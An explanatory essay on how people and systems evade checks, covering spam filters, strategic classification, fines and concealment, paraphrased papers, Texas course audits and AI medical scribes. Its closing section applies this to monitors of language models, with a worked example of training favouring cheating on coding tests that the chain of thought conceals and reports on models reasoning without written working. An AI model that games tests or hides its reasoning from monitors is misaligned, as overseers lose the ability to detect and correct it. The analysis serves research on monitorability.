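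A better check lowers *p*, but *p* has to fall much further when versions are cheap. Rewording stops paying once *p* is below 0.2 if a version costs 20, but only once *p* is below 0.001 if a version costs 0.1. In the second case, the check has to block more than 999 of every 1,000 versions.

The marketplace could instead penalise each failed try. The seller expects (1 − *p*)/*p* = 9 failures before the first success, so if the marketplace always collects the penalty, it has to exceed 99/9 = 11 to make rewording unprofitable. If the marketplace collects only one penalty in 20, each has to exceed 220.

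Closing an account after three failures is a weak deterrent when the seller can open another. Three tries give the seller a 27% chance of passing and an average profit of about 27, so the seller will keep opening accounts unless each new one costs more than that. An identity check can matter more than a ban because it can raise that cost.

### A filter and a sender that respond to each other

The value of *p* can change because the checker can adapt to the edits. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a sender.

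The sender starts with a message *x*. Changing it to another message *x′* costs *W*(*x*, *x′*), which can include sales lost because the new text is less persuasive. The sender gains Δ*U* if a message gets through instead of being blocked. The sender finds the cheapest *x′* that the filter would pass and sends it if *W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*.

For example, suppose a marketplace blocks listings that score 4 or more, and "Guaranteed cure for arthritis" scores 5. Replacing "cure" with a weaker word lowers the score to 2 but costs the seller 6 in lost sales. Adding "consult your doctor" instead lowers the score to 3 and costs 1. The seller will add the phrase if passing is worth more than 1.

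A filter's designer who knows these costs can work backwards from the edited message. The adapted filter calculates how likely a spammer is to send *x′* by adding up the probabilities of all the originals that would lead to it:

*P*ₐ(*x′* | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* that the sender would send as *x′*

If many blocked messages have *x′* as their cheapest disguise, then *x′* is suspicious even though the original filter would have passed it.

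Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated a sender who could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The table shows the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing spam.

| Sender's edits | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adapted filter |
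|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not applicable |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With added words, the adapted filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one blocked two. The adapted filter assumes that spammers disguise every message they can, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is probably legitimate. This assumption is risky because a spammer who didn't bother to edit such a message could get it through.

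The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, and instead studies how an attacker could learn about it.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated spammers and a spam filter that kept responding to each other. Spammers added words that the filter associated with legitimate email, and the filter learned to associate those words with spam. Spammers then stopped using them, so the filter began to associate them with legitimate email again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The simulated spammers always treated the filter as an ordinary naive Bayes filter, so more sophisticated spammers might have behaved differently.

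### Choosing a rule that allows for gaming

A checker can try to avoid this cycle by choosing a rule that accounts for how people will respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which the checker first publishes a rule *f*, which accepts (1) or rejects (−1) each set of features. A person whose real features are *x* can then present features *y* instead, at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*). Going from −1 to 1 is a gain of 2, so a person who would be rejected changes their features if the cost of getting accepted is less than 2.

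The checker wants *f* to give the right answer about the person's original features. If *h*(*x*) is the right answer and Δ(*x*) is what the person presents, the checker maximises the probability that

*f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that considers how many books applicants' families own, because the number is closely related to success at school. Parents who know this can buy books. Suppose the school wants to admit children whose families originally owned more than 50 books, each extra book costs 0.1, and admission is worth 2 to a family. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, since 20 would cost as much as admission is worth. The school should therefore set the threshold at 70, because a family with 51 books will buy the 19 it needs, while a family with 50 would need 20 and won't find it worthwhile.

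The school now makes the right decision about every child, but families who owned between 51 and 69 books have to buy more to prove that they already qualified. In the model, the checker aims only for accuracy, so this waste doesn't count against the rule. If the price of a book fell to 0.01, the threshold would have to rise to 250, and if books were free, no threshold would work.

The same approach works with many features if the cost of changing them has the form

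*c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*))

where *c*₁ measures what the person already has and *c*₂ measures what the presented features would cost to obtain. The best rule then sets a threshold on *c*₂, so it gives most weight to the features that are most expensive to fake.

Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers would lose little by adding words but a lot by removing a link or phone number, because a spam message may be useless without one. Their rule classified the reviews more accurately than a standard classifier, even with only a little gaming and even when they had estimated these losses badly. They simulated the spammers' responses from assumed losses, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted.

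For more complicated costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even a rule that small changes can't improve is generally hard to find. A checker may therefore have to settle for a rule that is good enough.

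### Gaming and real improvement

Both models treat any change in the features as deception. But some people respond to a rule by doing what it was meant to encourage, as when Italian businesses declared more of their revenue to reach a published threshold. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a checker can get people to improve instead of gaming the rule.

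In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, putting *x*ⱼ into action *j*. The checker can't see the actions, only features that depend on them:

*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(Σⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ)

Here *α*ⱼᵢ is how much a unit of effort on action *j* contributes to feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ converts the total into *F*ᵢ, the feature that the checker measures. The checker gives each feature a weight *β*ᵢ and calculates the score *H* = Σ *β*ᵢ*F*ᵢ, which the person tries to maximise.

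Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Studying raises each mark more slowly, but if the teacher adds the two marks together, it adds 4 points an hour to the total and cheating adds 3. If the test counts for 90% of the grade, the student cheats on it, because cheating adds 2.7 points an hour to the grade and studying adds only 2.

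Kleinberg and Raghavan found a simple test of whether suitable weights exist. To earn the same points as one hour of studying, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying. That totals 4/3 hours, which is more than an hour, so the teacher can choose weights that make studying the best option. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 0.8 hours, and the student would never study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any scheme that rewards higher marks can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too.

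The same test applies to a marketplace that scores both the text of a listing and an outside record of customers' complaints. Suppose a unit of effort raises both scores by 2 if spent on real compliance, raises the text score by 10 if spent on rewording, and raises the record score by 2.2 if spent on faking customer reports. Matching the gains from one unit of compliance by rewording and faking reports takes 2/10 + 2/2.2, or about 1.1 units. Because this is more than one unit, the marketplace can still make compliance the best choice. For example, if it gives the record six times as much weight as the text, a unit of effort earns 14 points for compliance, 13.2 for faking reports and 10 for rewording.

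Even if rewording took no effort, suitable weights would exist as long as faking the record took at least as much effort as complying. No weights would work if faking it took less. Ecuador's tax notices failed because the record was too easy to fake. Firms could offset their added revenue with costs that the authority could not easily check.

The model assumes that people use their whole budget of effort to raise their score. But a seller who only needs to pass may stop once the listing is accepted, and some sellers may not understand the rule well enough to choose the best action. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass/fail checks and to people with incomplete knowledge of the rule.

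### When retraining settles

Operators often don't know enough about how much effort or money rewording takes to design a rule this way, so they retrain the check on recent examples and hope it eventually stops needing changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which retraining reaches that point.

Let *θ* stand for the settings of a model, such as the weights that a spam filter gives to words. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of messages that people send when those settings are in use, and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the error that the filter makes on a message *Z*. Retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the messages sent under the previous settings:

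*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) over *D*(*θ*ₜ)

The process reaches a stable point when retraining returns the settings already in use.

As a simplified example of what can go wrong, suppose that when a filter ignores a certain word, spammers use it freely, and the best weight for it at the next retraining is 3. Each point of weight the filter gives the word makes spammers use it less, which lowers the best weight at the next retraining by *s*. The new weight is then 3 − *s* × (old weight).

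| Spammers' sensitivity, *s* | Weight after each of four retrainings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 3, −1.5, 5.25, −4.875 | Swings grow |

The middle row resembles the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in behaviour and the error function meets certain conditions. Otherwise, it may never converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which retraining converges for neural networks, and an example in which it alternates between two models forever.

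*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining settles in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the middle row, training equally on the last two rounds would give weights of 3, 1.5, 0.75, 1.875 and 1.69, which gradually approach 1.5. The filter no longer drops a word as soon as spammers stop using it.

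A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles at a setting of 0.25, but a setting of 0.33 gives a smaller average error because it also makes the coin more predictable. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions. However, even the optimal filter may miss a lot of spam.

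The theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. This assumption fails when a spammer discovers a new trick, because an operator who brought back last year's filter would receive different messages than before. Responses can also change abruptly. If thousands of sellers each pay 10 per version and gain 100 from passing, a rise in the pass rate from just below 0.1 to just above it makes rewording profitable for all of them at once.

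### Heavier fines and more concealment

People facing penalties can also spend money to avoid being caught. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that detecting offences is expensive, while a fine merely transfers money from the offender to the government. On this view, the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best once offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught.

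Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, uses a simple calculation to explain why raising fines makes concealment more valuable. If the fine is $100,000, reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender. Doubling the fine doubles that value to $2,000, so more kinds of concealment become worth paying for.

The table gives an example with invented figures. Without concealment, the chance of detection is 50%. If the offender spends *a* dollars on concealment, the chance falls to 50% × 2,000/(2,000 + *a*). The offender chooses *a* to minimise the sum of this spending and the expected fine.

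| Fine | Spending on concealment | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $8,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| $400,000 | $18,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $38,000 |

Quadrupling the fine halves the chance of detection, but it still makes the offence more expensive. Someone who would gain $30,000 from the offence is deterred only by the higher fine. Someone who would gain $50,000 offends under either fine, but spends $10,000 more on concealment under the higher one. Sanchirico argues more generally that heavier fines deter some people, but lead those who still offend to put more effort into concealment, which has no benefit to society.

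Later work has found that the best fine depends on how offenders respond. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) showed that a higher fine can make a more serious offence profitable, because the offender invests more in avoiding detection. Making the fine rise more steeply with the seriousness of the offence avoids this problem. In Langlais's model in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, the maximum fine is still best if offenders' concealment depends more on how often they are punished than on how severely.

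A penalty of 11 per failed try makes the expected penalty equal to the seller's gain, but *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* finds that setting penalties this way is not generally optimal once avoidance has a cost. A seller might spend money on disposable accounts so that the marketplace can't collect the penalty.

Punishing concealment gives people a reason to hide the concealment too. Sanchirico describes a lawsuit in which a court ordered the bank Morgan Stanley to produce emails. The bank held some back, and then failed to produce documents about whether it had done so. Penalties for concealment still make the original offence less attractive, because they add to what an offender stands to lose. But Sanchirico argues that it is often better to design investigations so that efforts at concealment achieve less. Checks on fax numbers and internet addresses could have done this in the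 sanctions cases.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation of ten expected tries depends on the tries being independent, and they often aren't. If a sender learns from each rejection, as in the Hotmail experiments, later versions have a better chance of passing than earlier ones.

Failures can also be correlated across versions. Suppose that one check in five lets half of all versions through, the others block every version, and the seller doesn't know which kind is in use. The first version has a 10% chance of passing, but each failure makes it more likely that the check blocks every version. If each version costs 0.1, the seller should give up after seven failures. The overall chance of success is then about 20%, whereas a seller whose versions each had an independent 10% chance would almost certainly succeed eventually.

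The models also leave out delays. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the filter responds as soon as the sender has moved, but brand owners took about two months to seize a typical counterfeit store. Suppose a seller needs ten tries to find a version that passes, and that version earns 10 a day until the checker learns to block it. The version earns 100 if that takes ten days, but only 10 if it takes one. Retraining in one day instead of ten would stop a seller who pays 2 per try, because ten tries cost 20, but not one who pays 0.1, because ten tries cost 1.

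Stricter rules also burden honest parties. Sanchirico notes that when penalties rise, innocent people may also spend more on evidence to protect themselves. *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof* finds that when offenders can avoid detection, the best standard of proof is weaker than the usual civil standard of "more likely true than not". But a weaker standard also makes it easier to punish innocent people.

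How much honest sellers pay depends on what the rule charges for and how often evaders avoid paying. Charging every seller just over 9.9 per submission would deter the seller whose versions cost 0.1, but honest sellers would pay it every time. Charging 11 only for blocked listings would deter the same seller, and if the check wrongly blocks 2% of honest listings, honest sellers would pay an average of 0.22 per submission. However, if evaders use disposable accounts and pay only one penalty in 20, the penalty has to rise to 220. Honest sellers who trade under their own names would still pay every penalty, so their average cost would rise to 4.40 per submission.

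## What language models change for the writer and the checker

Whether rewording is worthwhile depends largely on how much effort each new version takes, and language models have made fluent versions very easy to produce. They also help the checker by making it easier to read a text for its meaning and compare it with other records. Software could reword text long before language models existed, but it did so badly, and some of the results were published in scientific journals.

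### Odd synonyms in scientific papers

*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) reports published papers in which technical terms had been replaced one word at a time. Artificial intelligence became "counterfeit consciousness", signal to noise became "flag to clamor", and random forest, a machine-learning method, became "arbitrary timberland".

The researchers searched for 30 of these phrases in May 2021 and found the most matches in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal. The journal's median time to accept a paper had dropped from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, so reviewers may not have read the papers closely. Cabanac and colleagues suspected rewriting or translation software, and noted that free websites produced the same kind of gibberish, but they had no definitive proof. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) attributes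 the phrases to paraphrasing tools that authors used to escape plagiarism detection.

A synonym dictionary handles each word separately, but a technical term has its meaning only as a whole. "Random" can mean "arbitrary", and a forest is a kind of timberland, but no computer scientist calls a random forest an "arbitrary timberland". Such "tortured phrases" are therefore much rarer in honest papers than the original terms, just as "vi@gra" was in honest email. A program called the Problematic Paper Screener looks for papers that contain several of these phrases. A person then checks each match, partly because papers about tortured phrases contain them too.

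Finding phrases that nobody has listed yet is harder. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of them, but 39% of what it flagged was legitimate wording.

A language model chooses words to fit their context, so it can keep the term "random forest" and rewrite the sentence around it. Every phrase in the result may also occur in legitimate papers, in which case a list of fingerprints won't catch it. A checker can still look for statistical signs of machine writing, as Cabanac and colleagues did with a detector built for GPT-2, an early language model. But such a detector shows at most that software wrote the text, and many honest authors use software to translate or polish their English.

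### Cheaper rewriting and cheaper reading

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers benchmark questions, and the cost of rewording may fall at a different rate. If it falls at the same rate, a version that costs 20 now will cost about 1.50 in a year and 0.12 in two years. At 0.12 per version, the seller in the earlier cost example, who gains 100 by passing, would profit from rewording even if the check blocked 99.8% of versions.

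Language models lower only the cost of writing. If each submission also needs a new account that costs 2, the total cost per submission can't drop below 2, and the seller should give up once fewer than 2% of versions pass. Identity checks and penalties therefore matter more as writing gets cheaper.

The checker benefits from the same fall in prices. A marketplace that can afford to run a language model on one listing in 169 could run it on every listing two years later for the same money. But the marketplace has to pay to check every honest listing and every failed attempt, while a seller pays only for their own versions.

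Spammers already use language models, and some companies reportedly draft their filings with AI readers in mind. AI-assisted rewording is also likely at Texas universities, where administrators told professors to revise their course descriptions, and in American medical billing.

### Course descriptions in Texas

In September 2025, a dispute over a lesson on gender identity at Texas A&M University led to the professor's firing and the university president's resignation. Officials said the course did not match its catalogue description. Several public universities then announced course audits, as a new state law gave regents appointed by the governor more authority over what universities teach.

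The Texas A&M University System used OpenAI's models to search syllabi and course descriptions. In an early test, its chief strategy officer, Korry Castillo, asked how many courses at one university discussed feminism. Each slight change in the question's wording produced a different number, according to internal emails obtained by The Texas Tribune (2025). Whether the tool counted a course could therefore depend on the administrator's wording as well as the professor's. The university system said it was still testing the tool and that people would make the decisions.

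Texas State University selected 280 courses for review. According to its *Institutional Curricular Review Process* (2025), 110 of these were core courses that it added as a block, and staff picked out the other 170. (The University Star, the student newspaper, cites documents that put the total at 685.) Administrators discouraged words such as "dismantling" and suggested more neutral course titles. For example, "Combating Racism in Healthcare" might become "Race and Public Health in America". They also supplied an AI writing assistant prompt for finding language that signalled advocacy and writing three alternatives without it.

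The people running the check had therefore handed out both the words to avoid and a tool for avoiding them.

Neither Texas A&M nor Texas State is known to have used AI for both screening and rewriting. Texas A&M's vice chancellor for academic affairs confirmed in January 2026 that the university system had used AI to screen courses, according to WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President*. Texas A&M professors and department heads modified hundreds of syllabi, but the university hasn't said whether they used AI. Texas State's process document says only that staff identified courses through "content analysis", and a spokesperson declined to explain how that was done.

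It is also unclear how much of the rewording was evasive. Texas State wanted neutral descriptions, so a professor who wrote one was complying with that part of the rule. But the university also wanted "value-neutral instruction", and its review covered course outlines and teaching materials. A professor who changed the title but gave the same lectures might satisfy the people reading the catalogue without achieving what the policy intended. Texas State would not tell the Tribune whether it had revised or removed any classes.

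Texas A&M reports that it reviewed about 5,400 syllabi for spring 2026 and cancelled six courses, or 0.11%. Deans sent 54 courses to the president and provost for a final decision, and the president granted 48 exceptions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the cancelled courses included Introduction to Race and Ethnicity and Religions of the World.

Cancelling a course changes what students learn. The effect of modifying hundreds of syllabi is harder to judge, because Texas A&M published no comparison of the new syllabi with what professors taught. Its rules forbid professors from teaching material that isn't in the approved syllabus, so deleting a topic from a syllabus may also have removed it from the classroom.

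The most direct evidence about teaching comes from Texas Tech University, which reviewed its courses under similar restrictions but doesn't appear to have used AI. In the Texas Tech Faculty Senate's *Faculty Senate Response Committee Survey Results* (2026), about half of those who answered said they had chosen to change their course content, and 150 people reported effects on 277 courses. Only 367 people took part, and 85% of their comments were negative, so critics of the policy may be overrepresented.

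The survey didn't separate reworded syllabi from changed lessons, but some of the effects went beyond wording. Respondents said the policy had curtailed performances of operas by Handel and Mozart because women had to sing some of the male roles.

### Medical notes and billing codes

American insurers generally pay doctors more for complicated visits and hospitals more for patients with complications. The doctor's notes must support the billing codes, so a fuller note can justify a higher payment for the same care. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. Other software suggests billing codes based on notes and test results.

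Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. They measured billing in relative value units, which reflect the work and expense of a service. After adoption, scribe users billed 1.81 more units a week relative to their colleagues, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims.

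Some of the increase came from additional visits, since scribe users had 0.80 more a week. Billing per visit rose by 0.04 units, which would add 0.8 units a week for a physician with 20 weekly visits, less than half of the total increase. The study could not show whether the higher billing per visit came from extra services, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

Scribe vendors report larger effects. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an 11% rise in billing units at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by the scribe's vendor. They point out that busy doctors often leave out longstanding conditions, so many of the added diagnoses may be correct.

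Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. Trilliant suspects that doctors had previously billed too little. But Trilliant didn't compare these systems with others, the billing rules changed in 2021, and AI scribes became common only late in the period.

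Unlike these studies, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) checks the codes against treatment. It uses hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers and focuses on anaemia caused by heavy bleeding in childbirth, a diagnosis that can raise the payment. Doctors often treat this anaemia with a blood transfusion, which appears separately on the claim.

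The table shows the percentage of maternity admissions with each code.

| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, anaemia diagnoses rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by 0.4, so the wording on the claims changed far more than this treatment did. But these hospitals started with about half as many anaemia diagnoses as the rest, and may have been missing real cases. If the other hospitals' rate was about right, only about half of the increase was excess, and the rest corrected the earlier shortfall.

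Doctors can also treat anaemia without a transfusion. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, quotes an expert saying that many patients need only iron, medication or monitoring, and that "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis".

An audit provides stronger evidence of exaggeration. At one hospital system with unusually fast growth, anaemia diagnoses rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024. An insurer reviewed cases there with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. The insurer had a financial interest in the result, and the system was an extreme case, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

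Wennberg and colleagues suggest that AI contributed to the increase because the rise coincided with the spread of AI scribes and coding software. But they didn't know which hospitals in the data used these tools, and they cite earlier research that found hospitals billing for more severe cases from 2012 to 2019, before the tools were common.

Hospitals dispute that they are exaggerating. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that patients are sicker and cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. That is weak evidence, because the index averages the payment weights of the categories that hospitals bill, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

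The AHA also complains that insurers use automated rules to cut payments without reading the notes, and that they often reverse the cuts on appeal. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. These insurers clearly automate their decisions, but neither the AHA nor Dai and colleagues show that language models are reading the notes, so the evidence doesn't yet support the common picture of one language model writing notes for another to review.

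A rule based only on the billing code is unaffected by better-written notes, but it also cuts payments to doctors who coded correctly. Dai and colleagues recommend that auditors compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits. A recording isn't fully independent, since the doctor takes part in the conversation and the scribe's operator may store it. But comparing the two could reveal a diagnosis in the note that nobody discussed, and a language model could do this far more cheaply than a person.

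### Accuracy of language models as compliance checkers

A model that understands what a text means should be harder to fool with synonyms. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise breaches of Chinese financial rules in conversations with chatbots. They wrote questions that broke these rules, disguised some of them, and paired them with innocent questions in similar words. For example, one question asked how to fabricate financial statements and its pair asked how to identify fabricated ones, so a model couldn't separate the two by looking for "fabricate".

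Financial experts then labelled 1,020 questions and the chatbots' answers to them. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The top row is the calculated score for a program that flags everything.

| Checker | Users' questions | Chatbots' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 84 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small general model | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1, a large general model | 74 | 64 |
| FinGuard, based on Qwen3-8B | 90 | 85 |

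A model that flagged every question would score well because 73% of the questions broke the rules. GPT-5.1 scored lower than that, and FinGuard's score of 90 is less impressive than it looks. The answers are a better test because only 31% of them were violations, and FinGuard clearly did best on them. Training on the specific rules made a small model more accurate than a much larger one. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so current models may do better without special training.

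Dou and colleagues don't report false positive rates. Given its score on the answers, FinGuard could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to about 15% of the compliant ones. If it made as many false positives as false negatives, the rate would be about 6.5%. A bank that used it on 10,000 answers, 100 of which broke the rules, would catch about 85 of those and, at that 6.5% rate, wrongly flag about 640 others. Staff could review 725 answers much faster than 10,000, but the bank couldn't sensibly block all 725 automatically.

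The experts' labels also limit what the test can show. Initial agreement among the experts was 86.9%, and the researchers dropped 30 cases on which the experts never agreed, although a check in actual use would have to decide cases like those.

FinGuard adapted quickly to unfamiliar rules after training on questions it generated from ten policy documents from new sources. Going by the F1 scores, it caught 52 of 100 violating questions before this training and 88 afterwards. An operator might therefore be able to update such a check when a rule changes without first collecting examples of people breaking it. But all 100 questions were violations, so the model could have improved simply by flagging more of everything.

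Older models did much worse at checking financial reports. In the tests by Berger and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged about 72% on international accounting standards and 59% on German ones. Of the 100 international items, 82 were non-compliant, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher. In the UK trial on alcohol advertising, the model missed about a third of the problem advertisements.

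### Which side gains more

The evidence suggests that the writer has the advantage when a check uses only the text. In the laboratory test on spam, rewriting messages with a language model got far more of them past SpamAssassin than replacing words with dictionary synonyms did. SpamAssassin relied largely on fixed rules. A checker that analyses meaning should be harder to evade, but none of the compliance tests measured how much harder. FinGuard's test included disguised questions, but the people who wrote them couldn't see FinGuard's decisions and try again, as a spammer or an advertiser can.

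When a check can use evidence from outside the text, language models probably help the checker more. Better wording in a medical note doesn't add a transfusion to the claim or a diagnosis to the recording of the visit. Such evidence also made the check on Chinese companies' claims about AI much more accurate. Regulators have always been able to make these comparisons in a few audits, and cheap models could let them do it for every claim.

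That conclusion combines separate studies, because none of them tracked what the same people wrote and did before and after adopting a language model. Holmgren and colleagues knew when each physician got a scribe, but had no independent evidence of how complicated the visits were. Wennberg and colleagues could compare diagnoses with treatment, but didn't know which hospitals used AI.

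## What the cases predict for monitors of language models

A language model can help someone evade a check, or it can itself be the party that a check examines. The earlier cases apply almost directly to the first situation, because a spammer who has a model rewrite an email still decides what to hide, sees which versions fail and bears any penalty. The main difference is that the spammer can produce more versions for less money.

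In the second, newer situation, developers let models work as agents, which write and run code or browse the web with little supervision. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, often another language model, reads the reasoning, the actions or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well this works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence".

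### Selection without intent

A model can learn to write text that passes a monitor without knowing that the monitor exists, whereas the bank staff who removed Iranian names from payment messages knew why they were doing it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. If the monitor's decisions affect the score, training favours wording that passes the monitor.

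Suppose a model can pass a coding test by solving the problem or by cheating. At first, 50% of its attempts are honest, 40% cheat and mention the cheating in the reasoning, and 10% cheat without mentioning it. Honest attempts pass half the time, cheating always passes, and each pass earns a reward of 1. A monitor reads the reasoning and cancels the reward for 90% of the attempts that mention cheating. The average reward is then 0.5 for honest attempts, 0.1 for cheating that is mentioned, and 1 for cheating that is not. In a very simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average reward and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

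| Rounds of training | Honest | Cheats and mentions it | Cheats without mentioning it | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 64.1% | 10.3% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 54.6% | 1.7% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 38.4% | 0.2% | 61.4% | 61.6% |

After one round, the monitor seems to be working, because there is less cheating of any kind. By the third round, the monitor detects almost nothing, and the model cheats more than it did at the start. In real training, the model would also get better at solving the problems honestly, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the pressure.

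Intention is also hard to measure. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* notes that current models seem to lack reasons to evade a monitor, and that a model with a reason might still fail or report itself honestly. The study therefore tested controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what may appear in one's reasoning. Controllability indicates what a model could do if it had a motive to evade a monitor or if training pushed it toward evasion.

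A developer gets the same bad code whether or not the model meant to hide the cheating, but intent helps predict whether a different monitor would catch it. Wording that training favored because it got past one monitor may not get past another, whereas a model that was trying to avoid detection could adjust its wording to both.

### How a model differs from a firm

Standard Chartered paid hundreds of millions of dollars for hiding its customers, but a model has no money or licence to lose. The theory about fines and concealment applies to a model only if a penalty is part of its training score or falls on the company that built or used it. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The sanctions cases illustrate the problem, since prosecutors relied on memos in which bank staff had written down their reasons. The nearest equivalent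 for a model is its written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

Developers have powers over a model that no regulator has over a bank. They can run it on the same task a thousand times with one detail changed, then retrain or withdraw it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test, one of which is based on such interventions. Developers can also keep a monitor's decisions out of training, so the model never learns from them. An email provider can't hide its filter's decisions from spammers, because they can always see whether their messages arrive.

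A developer may run many copies of one model, and the copies share its habits. If 1,000 separate firms each had a 1% chance of discovering a trick, about ten would discover it. If a single model had a 1% chance of picking up the trick in training, the expected number of copies with the trick, out of 1,000, would also be ten, but the monitor would face it in either all of the copies or none of them.

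Habits shared by every copy of a model are easier to find and fix, though. If a habit appears in 10% of a model's transcripts and a reviewer can recognise it, reading 30 random transcripts gives a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Retraining the model then corrects every copy. A regulator, by contrast, has to obtain each bank's emails separately.

### Prediction 1: checks on wording fail before checks on facts

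Swapping in a synonym can get a false claim past a word filter, but not past a check against the wages an employer has reported. Similarly, a monitor of a language model can read the model's written reasoning, or it can check facts such as which files the model changed and whether its code works. If the pattern carries over, monitors that depend on the reasoning should become less effective before those that check the facts.

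AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, researchers measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning can't catch a plan the model never writes down.

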